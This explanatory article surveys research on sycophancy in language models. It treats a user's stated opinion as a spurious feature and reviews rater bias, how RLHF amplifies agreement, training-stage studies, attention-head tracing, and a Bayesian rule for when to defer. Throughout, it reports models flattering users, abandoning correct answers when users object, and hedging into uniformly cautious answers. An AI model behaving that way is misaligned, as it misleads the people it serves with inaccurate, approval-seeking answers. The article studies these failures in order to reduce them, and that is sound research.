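# Training language models to be invariant to users' stated opinions

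## What does it mean to call a user's opinion a spurious feature?

When people ask a chat assistant a question, they often mention what they already think, and the assistant's answer tends to move towards their opinion whether or not they are right. Some researchers treat this as a case of an older problem in machine learning, the *spurious feature*, which is a detail of the input that correlated with the right output in the training data but doesn't reliably predict it elsewhere. They propose training for *invariance*, so that the assistant's answer stays the same when the user's stated opinion changes.

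A user can ask "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" without giving an opinion, or add "I believe the answer is No", which is correct, or "I believe the answer is Yes", which is wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, put 12,165 yes/no questions from real Chinese search queries to three Chinese models in these three ways. The models could reply Yes, No or Uncertain. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, Qwen-Plus was right 61.3% of the time when the user gave no opinion, 71.0% when the user favoured the right answer and 56.1% when the user favoured the wrong one.

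The prompt without the user's opinion is the *clean prompt*, and the prompt with it is the *cued prompt*. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses *cue* to mean text that points to one answer without giving valid evidence for it. A cue can be, for example, a planted earlier answer or a set of worked examples whose answers all have the same letter. The main case here is the bare user opinion, a view on the question given without reasons.

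*Sycophancy* means moving towards the user's view further than the evidence for that view warrants. This is close to the account of factual errors that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*. It is narrower than the older usage of Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), who applied the word to any unwanted seeking of human approval in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. Shapira and colleagues add that one has to judge a change of answer by the support available when the model gave it. Whether the user later turns out to be right doesn't matter, because the model had no access to that information. By this standard, Qwen's gain with correct users and its loss with mistaken ones may come from a single habit, because the added sentence has the same form in both cases.

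Gupta and colleagues measure the gain and the loss separately. *Harmful-cue following* is the share of a model's correct answers on the clean prompt that change to the cued answer when a wrong cue is added. *Helpful-cue following* is the share of its wrong answers on the clean prompt that become correct when a right cue is added. They call a fix *selective* if it lowers harmful-cue following by at least five percentage points and lowers helpful-cue following by no more than half as much.

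### Birds and their backgrounds

The standard example of a spurious correlation uses photographs of birds. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) pasted cut-out birds onto new backgrounds and trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds had water behind them and 95% of the landbirds had land. Only 56 of the 4,795 images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and in such data the background is an easy and nearly reliable guide to the type of bird. The network was 97.3% accurate on average, with test images weighted to the proportions of the training set, but 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

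*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious if there is reason to think later data will not show it in the same form. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) instead treats a dependence as spurious if the analyst decides it should not matter. The first definition relies on a prediction about the world, and the second on a judgement about the task. The background in a bird photo is spurious under both, but a user's opinion may be spurious under only the second. Users might continue to be right more often than not in every population tested, and a developer might still hold that a model's answer about the capital of Australia should not depend on who is asking.

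The bird example applies to users' opinions in two ways, because a developer can train a model either on correct answers or on people's ratings of answers.

| | Bird photographs | Training on correct answers | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | The background | The user's opinion | Agreement between the response and the opinion |
| Label or reward | The kind of bird | The correct answer | The rater's preference |
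| Link in training | Most birds stand on a matching background | Most users who state a view are right | Raters tend to favour agreement |
| Shift that breaks it | A waterbird on land | A user who is wrong | A good response that contradicts the user |

The third column is a supposition about the data that may not hold for a given training set. The fourth has direct support from Sharma and colleagues, who analysed 15,000 pairs of responses that people had compared and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred. Here the spurious feature is a relation between prompt and response, so one can stop rewarding agreement as well as hide the opinion. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) takes this approach and treats sycophantic bias, like response length, as an attribute that should not affect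 a response's score.

### The definition

Write the question as *q*, the user's opinion as *u* and the model's answer as *f*(*q*, *u*). A clean prompt is the case where *u* is empty. The model is *counterfactually invariant* to the opinion if

*f*(*q*, *u*) = *f*(*q*, *u*′) for all *u* and *u*′.

This is Veitch and colleagues' definition, written in the notation of the opinion case. Because *u* can be the empty opinion, the equation applies both when we compare a cued prompt with its clean version and when we compare a mistaken user with a correct one. It also assumes that we can change *u* without changing *q*, which is easy when a user asks for the capital of Australia and much harder when a user asks what is wrong with their own argument.

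Researchers interpret "the same answer" in two ways. For free text, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, require only that the two responses have the same meaning. A stricter reading compares probabilities. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without one added line, such as "I think the answer is B", and recorded the probability of each letter. They measured the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one as a difference of log-probabilities, and called the amount by which the added line reduced this lead the *push*. Suppose a model gives its own answer 70% and the user's option 20%, and the added line changes these to 50% and 40%. The lead falls from ln(70/20) ≈ 1.25 to ln(50/40) ≈ 0.22, a push of about 1.03. The model still chooses the same letter,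 so it passes the looser test, but the user's opinion has removed most of the lead. The same push would have changed the answer if the lead had started below 1.03.

Invariance alone is also easy to achieve, since a model that replies "Uncertain" to everything satisfies the equation. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly note that a regression that uses no input features is invariant and almost useless, and Pres and colleagues warn that models can settle into overly cautious answers because those never conflict. Pres and colleagues therefore recommend combining consistency training with an ordinary objective that rewards good answers, or limiting how far the model may drift from its earlier version.

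### Four demands under one name

The literature uses "invariance" loosely for at least four conditions, and a model can meet one of them while failing another.

The equation above requires a model to give the same answer to both prompts in every matched pair, where the prompts ask the same question but state different opinions. Two methods train for this directly. Counterfactual augmentation adds training examples with altered opinions, and consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt that includes an opinion as it would to the same prompt without one.

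*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) uses causal reward modelling, which aims to make a score statistically independent of the unwanted feature. Independence is a property of a whole dataset, so one can check it without comparing two versions of the same case. Veitch and colleagues proved that counterfactual invariance implies independence under stated assumptions about what causes what in the data, but the reverse does not follow. For example, a reward model could favour agreement on history questions and disagreement on chemistry questions by the same margin. Agreeing and disagreeing responses would then have the same overall distribution of scores, even though the scores differed within every matched pair.

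The kind of independence required between answers and opinions also matters. If users are right 80% of the time, a model that ignores their opinions and is always right will still agree with them 80% of the time. Its answers therefore correlate strongly with their opinions, and penalizing that correlation would push the model into error. A sensible condition is that the model's answers should not vary with the user's opinion among questions that share the same correct answer, such as Yes. Even this can be too strict, since users and models tend to make mistakes on the same hard questions. Veitch and colleagues concede that their procedure discards more information than necessary when the feature and the rest of the input share a cause.

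Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, is meant to learn a representation Φ of the input, and a classifier *w* on top of it, such that no other classifier on Φ would do better in any environment. An *environment* is a source of data in which the spurious link has its own strength. In their example, cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. For common loss functions, the expected label given Φ must be the same in every environment. Suppose one environment consists of specialists who are right 90% of the time and another of novices who are right 60% of the time. The best weight on the user's opinion differs between them, so a representation that includes the opinion, with no sign of who is speaking, fails this requirement. If the two groups were equally reliable, a model that relied on users' opinions could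 meet it. IRM requires stability, so whether it removes the opinion depends on which environments the developer collects.

A model is group-robust if it performs well even on the group where it does worst. A *group* here is a set of examples in which the opinion relates to the truth in the same way, such as all cases where the user is wrong. Group distributionally robust optimization, which Sagawa and colleagues study, minimises the highest average loss of any group. Balancing the training data is a simpler method with the same goal. Neither method compares the model's answers to matched prompts.

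The results of Liu and colleagues show the gap between this demand and the first. With reasoning on, Doubao, one of their three models, was right on 62.8% of clean prompts and on 63.0% when the user favoured the wrong answer. But its wrong answers rose from 21.1% to 31.1%, while its "Uncertain" replies fell from 16.1% to 5.9%. The opinion changed many replies without lowering accuracy in the group of mistaken users.

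### How developers train an assistant

Each family of methods modifies some stage of an assistant's training. The developer first pretrains a model on a large body of text, which produces a *base model*. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer collects prompts *x* with good responses *y* and adjusts the model's parameters θ to increase the sum of log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), which makes those responses more probable.

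*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers. People see several responses to a prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer trains a *reward model* on these choices to score preferred responses higher, then trains the assistant to produce responses with high expected scores. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the assistant directly on pairs of responses to a prompt, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the dispreferred one, without a separate reward model.

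In their usual form, none of these objectives contains a term that compares *f*(*q*, *u*) with *f*(*q*, *u*′). Pres and colleagues blame failures such as sycophancy on scoring each prompt separately. They do not claim that separate scoring is what first causes models to follow the user's opinion, and Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested deferred to claims in the prompt, before any fine-tuning.

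The same tools can train invariance if the developer changes the data. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's response to a clean prompt and used SFT to train the model to give that response to the cued prompt. They also tried DPO, with the response to the clean prompt preferred over the response to the cued one. Neither method requires knowing the correct answer, so neither corrects a model whose original answer was wrong.

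### Two difficulties

A user's opinion may contain information the model lacks, unlike the pasted background in a bird photograph, which adds nothing for someone who can see the bird. A fully invariant model ignores that information along with the user's errors. Veitch and colleagues proved that, more generally, the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not always perform best in the worst case, because it excludes anything the unwanted feature affects, even information that would help in every setting.

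A model may score low on sycophancy simply because it is stubborn. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answer when the user, or a source described as trustworthy, asserted a different one, which was correct in half of the cases. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted the trustworthy source's suggestion only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet. Sycophancy can also look like sound updating. *BASIL* (2025), which compares models' probabilities with those that Bayes' rule prescribes, reports that when models updated too little, pressure from the user often moved them closer to the right probability by accident.

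The other difficulty is that the equation *f*(*q*, *u*) = *f*(*q*, *u*′) covers all opinions, however a user might state them, but a training set samples only a few. The model may learn something specific to the wording and position of those samples. Gupta and colleagues trained two small models with four kinds of consistency training, always placing a suggested answer before the question. When the cue also came first in testing, every method reduced the following of harmful cues by at least 80%. When the same kind of cue came after the answer options, two of the four methods reduced it by only 14% to 28%.

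## Why do models' answers follow users' opinions?

There are two main explanations for why an assistant's answer moves towards the user's opinion. One is that raters preferred responses that agreed with the user, and training on their ratings taught the model to use agreement as a shortcut. The opinion would then be a spurious feature, like the background of a photograph when a classifier uses it to identify a bird. The other is that the model treats the opinion as information that bears on the answer, as it does other statements in its prompt, but gives it too much weight. A developer can remove a shortcut without losing anything useful, but if the second explanation is right, training a model to ignore opinions may also teach it to ignore good information.

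### What raters prefer

The early evidence for the shortcut comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied human comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>)

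Here φ<sub>i</sub> is +1 if response A shows more of feature *i*, −1 if B does, and 0 if neither does; α<sub>i</sub> is that feature's weight, and σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>) converts the sum into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

All else equal, a single feature changed the probability that raters preferred a response by at most about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs did not always have the largest effect, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

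Sharma and colleagues then tested the two preferences against each other, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant from 2023, scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing response, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing response scored higher 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing response as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd-workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

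This bias competes with a preference for truth, and the effect of training on both is hard to predict. When Sharma and colleagues used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen answers followed users' suggestions less than before. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes, tendencies it already had when that stage began.

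### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more with mistaken users. Their analysis covers prompts in which the user holds a false view, and sorts responses into those that endorse the view and those that don't. Reinforcement learning usually maximises the expected reward *r* minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model π<sub>0</sub>. The ideal solution reweights every response *y* to a prompt *x* by its reward:

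π<sub>β</sub>(*y* | *x*) = π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) *e*<sup>β*r*(*x*, *y*)</sup> / *Z*

The number β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards, and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model agrees with the user with probability *p*, training changes that probability by

*p*(1 − *p*)(*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>0</sub>) / *Z*,

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>0</sub> are the averages of *e*<sup>β*r*</sup> over agreeing and correcting responses. Agreement rises exactly when *m*<sub>1</sub> is larger. Under weak pressure this amounts to asking which kind of response has the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can decide the outcome.

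Suppose every agreeing response earns a reward of 1, every correcting one earns 0, and β is 1. A model that agreed with the user 30% of the time will then agree 54% of the time, while a model that agreed 1% of the time will agree only 2.7% of the time. The same biased reward therefore raises agreement by many more percentage points in a model that already tends to agree.

The theory also predicts when raters' choices will produce a reward that favours agreement. Standard reward models assume that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. If raters' choices fit this assumption, the average reward favours agreement exactly when the log-odds of preferring the agreeing response, averaged over all pairs of an agreeing and a correcting response, are positive. This average can be negative even if raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that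 for nine in ten corrections, raters prefer agreement 60% of the time, but the tenth is so good that they prefer it 99% of the time. The average is then 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 ≈ −0.09, and weak optimization will reduce agreement.

To see which case is common, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of factual questions on which the user was mistaken. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of *N* responses produced more agreement as *N* grew, and on the remaining prompts it produced less. The theory thus predicts the direction of change well, but with these reward models, selection reduced agreement on most prompts. The theory also takes the starting level of agreement, *p*, as given.

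### Agreement at each stage of training

If the behaviour came from ratings, it should be weak until a model trains on them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three model families whose developers had released a copy of the model from each training stage. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user disputed it. Another measured how often it agreed with the user's stated position on politics, philosophy or language research, where 50% would be neutral.

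| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Shares user's position | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

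A third test, which measured excessive reassurance in personal advice, brought the number of comparisons to nine. Preference training raised the score in four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase was 11.7 points, for OLMo 3 on opinions. It came from a final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on checking answers rather than on raters' approval.

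Despite these results, raters may still be partly responsible. In all three families, the preferred responses in the preference data scored higher than the rejected ones along an internal direction that Yang and colleagues had linked to agreement. Much of the SFT data also came from frontier models that had gone through preference training, so raters' preferences may have influenced SFT indirectly.

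The table also mixes behaviours that may have separate causes. Yao and colleagues separated two of them by comparing a claim placed in the same prompt as the question with a message the user sends after the model answers. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of open models, each starting from a base model.

Models' pattern of responses to claims in the prompt was in place before any post-training. Yao and colleagues took ten pairs of added sentences, such as one quoting a professor and one quoting a stranger who is almost always wrong, and checked which sentence had more effect on the model's answer. Base models and the released models trained from them agreed on which sentence had more effect in 196 of 200 cases. Much of the effect didn't require a claim about which answer is correct. Adding "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor's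 statement that the answer is B.

In base models, a professor's statement or the user's own opinion added only about one unit of log-odds to the effect of this bare mention. Post-training raised that addition to two to four units in the OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lineages and left it roughly unchanged in the Llama-3.1 lineage. Released models still changed their answers less often than base models did, because post-training had made their initial answer's lead two to twenty times larger. A larger lead makes a model less likely to accept corrections as well as bad advice, so a low rate of changed answers doesn't show that the model weighs opinions sensibly.

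The pattern reversed in conversations where the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their correct answers, while every post-trained checkpoint gave them up more often than its base model did. Released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly.

When the user's reply named another option, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence was in the original prompt. Several models switched about as often whether they had favoured their original answer strongly or weakly. Evidence of a given strength should overturn a weak preference more often than a strong one, so Yao and colleagues call this behaviour compliance rather than updating. Qwen2.5 Instruct was an exception and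 kept most of the answers it had favoured most strongly.

The base models in the table above abandoned correct answers far more often than this, probably because Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to arguments and citations. Llama-3.1, the base model of Tülu 3, appears in both studies. It switched about half of the time when the user merely named another option, which is not far from the 59% in the table.

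It isn't clear that preference training causes models to comply with users' opinions. Among the Tülu 3 checkpoints, the one taken right after supervised fine-tuning changed its answer most often when a user objected without giving a reason, and DPO, a form of preference training, made this less common. In OLMo-2, it became more common at every training stage.

### The user as one source among many

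Base models already respond to claims from all kinds of speakers, so the user's opinion may have no special status. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 and on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a sentence supporting the wrong option that another model had picked as most plausible, and varied who made the claim.

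The models adopted a wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another unqualified person. An expert, a textbook or several independent sources swayed them far more than the user did. When the prompt gave a source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%, the models adopted answers from more accurate sources more often. A lookup tool's answer was especially influential, and for most models a user's report of the tool's answer was nearly as influential. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

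Shapira and colleagues also varied the audience. They told the model either that the user would see its answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both conditions, the model's score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, although separate checks showed that the models had understood who would read the answer. This is evidence against the idea that models work out what will please the reader in each case. It doesn't rule out a habit learned from approval, because a habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

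Smaller models seem to weigh sources more crudely than frontier models do. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, most with about seven or eight billion parameters, and found that a bare opinion led them to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Whether the user claimed to be a beginner or a professor changed the rate by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. An opinion swayed the models less when it was attributed to a third person, even a professor, than when the user stated it as their own. A user's claim about their own expertise is weaker evidence than a documented record, which may explain part of the contrast with the frontier models. But a model that gives a beginner and a professor nearly the same weight is not treating their opinions carefully as evidence.

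### Do deference and useful updating fall together?

If the same process makes models give in to users and follow reliable sources, reducing one behaviour should reduce the other. A comparison of Claude Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that it does. Opus gave in to users far less often than Sonnet, but it also followed reliable sources far less often, even when they were right, and it barely distinguished between them and users.

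Differences between models could simply reflect how readily each one changes its answers, so Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself, before and after applying remedies that need no training. They used system prompts that warned only about deferring to the user and, for two open models, *activation steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. Reductions in deference to users correlated with reductions in deference to reliable sources, at 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones. Remedies that reduced one more also tended to reduce the other more, though not necessarily by the same amount. These results leave open whether training could reduce deference to users without reducing deference to reliable sources.

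The researchers then looked for a shared cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each model, they collected 512 cases where the model gave in to a user. They estimated how much setting each weight *w* to zero would raise the loss ℓ on those responses, using −*w* ∂ℓ/∂*w* averaged over the cases. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one weight in ten million.

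With the original wordings and new questions, Llama's answers followed the user's opinion 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Setting 1,000 random weights of similar size to zero had no effect. The reduction also appeared with new phrasings and when users pushed back after an answer, and scores on general benchmarks changed little.

The pruned models also became less responsive to reliable sources, even though the cases used to choose which weights to prune included no such sources. In Llama, the shift towards a wrong answer from the user shrank by 35%, from 5.59 to 3.63 units of log-odds, while the shift towards a correct answer from a reliable source shrank by 53%, from 6.14 to 2.86. The result was better in Qwen, where the first shift shrank by 42% and the second by 25%.

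When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only cases with reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the original selection with fresh examples. Deference to users and useful updating therefore rely on some of the same weights, but many differ. Pruning also had no consistent effect on excessive praise for users' work or uncritical support for their personal choices, so the explanation based on updating may not extend beyond factual questions.

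### Where the opinion enters the computation

Language models process a prompt in successive layers, and *attention heads* within each layer move information from one word to another. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) ran the same question with and without a wrong opinion. They then copied parts of the computation from the run without the opinion over the matching parts of the run with it, to see which replacements restored the correct answer.

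In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the user's opinion began to influence the final position in the prompt at around layer 12. The model started to retrieve an answer there only at layer 17. Wang and colleagues had placed the effect later, at around layers 16–19, but they converted each layer's state into a preference among the answers, which misses information the model has not yet turned into an answer.

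A few attention heads in early layers carry most of the information about the user's opinion. On questions chosen because the opinion had changed the answer, replacing the output of four of these heads reduced agreement with the user from 100% to 13.5%. The heads seem to indicate which option the user favours rather than carry the answer itself, since their output had little effect when Chen and colleagues inserted it into an unrelated question. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same whether the user named a letter, described the answer in other words, or proposed the answer in a second turn. In Mistral and Gemma models, the information was spread over more heads.

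When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the model relied on a different set of attention heads, and only four of the top ten were the same. Several of the heads specific to this case encoded the model's original, correct answer, apparently to suppress it. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that models begin deferring to claims and giving in to objections at different points in training.

Chen and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, using a plain assertion with no speaker, "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both versions. The tuned model's top ten had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after tuning, where 1 means fully restoring the original answer. The heads that retrieve answers hardly changed. Post-training had strengthened a mechanism that already responded to claims, whether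 or not a user made them.

### Which remedy suits which cause?

The effect of merely mentioning an option on a model's answer fits the spurious-feature model best. A mention carries no evidence, so a model loses nothing by learning to ignore it. Base models already show the effect, so cleaner ratings alone would not remove it. Training on matched prompts addresses it more directly.

Changing an answer when the user merely objects also looks like a learned shortcut, because post-training adds this behaviour and the user has given no reason for the change. To correct it, the developer needs training examples with several turns, and should inspect the SFT data as well as the ratings. Examples with an opinion in the opening prompt may not be enough, because following that opinion and giving in to a later objection depend on largely different attention heads.

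A professor's statement or a tool's output is evidence, and even a bare opinion may be weak evidence, so the spurious-feature explanation doesn't fit the extra weight that a model gives to a claim because of its source. The error is in how much weight the model gives, and training for complete invariance would teach it to ignore evidence. A developer would need examples in which the model should follow a reliable source and examples in which it should resist an unsupported opinion, and would have to measure how the model does on both.

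Biased ratings mainly amplify a model's existing tendency to agree with users. Correcting the reward can stop reinforcement learning from adding to this tendency, but the agreement learned in earlier stages remains. Reducing that agreement before reinforcement learning starts would also limit the harm from any bias left in the reward, as shown by the difference between the models that began at 30% and 1%.

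## When should an answer ignore the user's opinion?

The more often users are right compared with the model, the more the model loses by ignoring their opinions on factual questions. Many other requests have no single right answer, so developers have to decide which parts of a response the user's opinion may affect.

### When should the user outweigh the model?

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The model is 75% confident in A, and it is right 75% of the time when it is this confident. The user says B. The user's *reliability*, *r*, is the probability that their stated answer is correct. Assume for now that the user's errors are independent of the model's.

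If B is correct, the user says B with probability *r*. If A is correct, the user says B with probability 1 − *r*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of B after hearing the user is

P(B) = 0.25*r* / (0.25*r* + 0.75(1 − *r*)).

For a user with a reliability of 0.9, this comes to 0.225 / 0.300 = 0.75, so the model should switch to B. For a user with a reliability of 0.6, it comes to 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33, so the model should stay with A.

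To get a general rule, write *c* for the model's confidence in A and take the odds of B against A:

P(B) / P(A) = (1 − *c*)/*c* × *r*/(1 − *r*).

B is more probable when this product exceeds 1, which happens exactly when *r* > *c*, so the model should switch when the user's reliability exceeds its own confidence. The same threshold applies to questions with more options if the model's remaining probability and the user's errors are both spread evenly over the other options.

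A user whose reliability is below the threshold should still affect the model's confidence. If the user with a reliability of 0.6 says B, the model's confidence in A should fall from 75% to 67%. If that user says A, it should rise to 82%. The model should give the same answer in both cases, but with different probabilities. On the scale Yao and colleagues used to measure the push from a stated opinion, a user with reliability *r* who disagrees justifies reducing the answer's lead by ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)), which is 0.41 for a reliability of 0.6 and 2.20 for 0.9. In several post-trained lineages, a stated opinion adds two to four units, which on a two-option question would be justified only for users who are right 88–98% of the time.

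The rule can improve accuracy substantially. Suppose a model is 95% confident on half of its questions and 60% confident on the rest, and the user is right 80% of the time on both halves. A model that always ignores the user gets 77.5% right, and one that always follows the user gets 80%. A model that follows the user only when it is unsure gets 87.5%.

Whether the user's errors are independent of the model's matters little for the threshold at which the answer should change. When the two disagree about two options, exactly one of them is right. If the user is right more often than the model on questions of this kind, the user is also right in more of their disagreements, because the cases where both are right add equally to both totals. Dependence does affect how much the user's opinion should change the model's probabilities. Suppose the model is right on 75% of questions and the user on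 60%. If their errors are independent, both are right on 45% of questions, and the user's answer has a 33% chance of being right when they disagree. If their errors overlap more, so that both are right on 55%, that chance is only 20%.

Users and models tend to find the same questions hard, so a developer who measures a user's reliability across all questions may overestimate it on the ones where the model is unsure. For example, a user who is right 80% of the time overall may be right only 55% of the time on questions where the model is 60% confident, in which case the model should keep its own answer.

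Independence also determines how to count several opinions. If three users with a reliability of 0.6 independently say B, the probability of B rises to 53% and the model should switch its answer to B. Three users who read the same web page count as one, and so does one user who repeats an opinion three times.

The model's confidence must also be accurate for the threshold to work. Pres and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident and that reinforcement learning can make this worse. A model that is 95% confident but right only 75% of the time will wrongly overrule a user who is right 90% of the time.

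### What may vary with the opinion?

The threshold applies only when there is a correct answer to be confident about. For other requests, it helps to separate a response's substance (the claims and recommendations it makes), its emphasis (which true points it explains at length) and its tone. The table uses the threshold for questions of fact and, for other requests, a judgement about what the user is asking for.

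| Request | Example | Should the substance vary with the opinion? | Should the emphasis vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact, bare opinion | "I think Sydney is the capital of Australia" | No | Yes, to address the mistake |
| Fact the user is well placed to know | "My lease ends in June" | Yes | Yes |
| Claim with an argument or document | "This trial shows that the drug works" | Only as far as the support justifies | Yes, to assess the support |
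| Contested political or moral question | "I'm against gun control. Am I right?" | No | Slightly, to add what the user has left out |
| Assessment of the user's own work | "I think my essay is excellent" | No | Yes, towards the user's aims |
| Advice that depends on values | "I prefer free time to money. Should I take this job?" | The recommendation, but not the facts | Yes |
| Request to argue for a view | "Argue that cities should limit building heights" | The conclusion, but not the facts | Yes |

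Tone towards the user may vary in every row. A response can be gentler with someone who is anxious about a mistake, as long as it still makes the mistake clear.

On *settled facts*, a model's confidence is often so high that almost no user passes the threshold, and people who ask a question are often unsure of the answer themselves. Ignoring an opinion given without reasons is therefore close to the best policy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes this position for objective questions, saying that the facts in a response "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". The assistant may acknowledge why someone might hold a view, but it "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". The word "solely" allows the assistant to change its answer because the user has supplied a reason. This wording dates from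 October 2025, and according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a revision in August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

An answer should not ignore what users say about facts they are well placed to know, such as their symptoms, the terms of their lease or the error message on their screen. The user has observed these facts, while the model can only guess at them. But the user may be less reliable about the explanation for what they observed. For example, a patient is a good source on having had chest pain for two days but a much weaker one on whether the cause is indigestion.

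An argument or document is part of the question *q*, and the user's agreement with it is the opinion *u*. A developer can test the two separately. The model's assessment should often change when the document changes, but it should stay the same if the user calls the same document convincing in one prompt and unconvincing in another. A user may also have picked only the evidence that suits their view, which is a reason to give that evidence less weight than a representative sample.

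A user's opinion on a *contested political or moral question* adds almost no new information, because millions of people are already divided over it. When asked whether euthanasia should be legal, for example, OpenAI wants the assistant to present relevant context, generally without taking a stance. When asked whether slavery should be legal, the assistant is supposed to state clearly that slavery is wrong. Neither instruction depends on the user's view.

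Personal disputes need a different condition, because the user is one of the parties. If the other party asks the same question, "Am I in the wrong?", a consistent model should give the opposite reply. Pres and colleagues call this kind of requirement *equivariance*, meaning that a given change to the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ELEPHANT* on 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had sided with the original poster in each case, and GPT-4o rewrote each story from the wrongdoer's side. In 48% of cases across 11 models, the model told both parties that they were not at fault. Some of these replies may be reasonable if the rewritten story leaves out damaging facts, because the model then has different evidence.

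When users ask about their own work, they want an assessment, and their opinion of the work is weak evidence of its quality. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a definition of the US electoral college that they feel is "kind of bad". The approved response says the definition is accurate and short, then suggests additions in case the reader wants more detail. OpenAI rejects a reply that praises the definition unreservedly and another that finds fault with it to match the user's feeling. The assessment should still take into account the user's purpose for the text, because a definition can be good for a quick explanation but poor for a textbook.

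When a user asks for advice, the right recommendation depends partly on the values they state. Someone who prefers free time to money should get different advice about a demanding job than someone who prefers money, but the model should give both the same estimate of the working hours.

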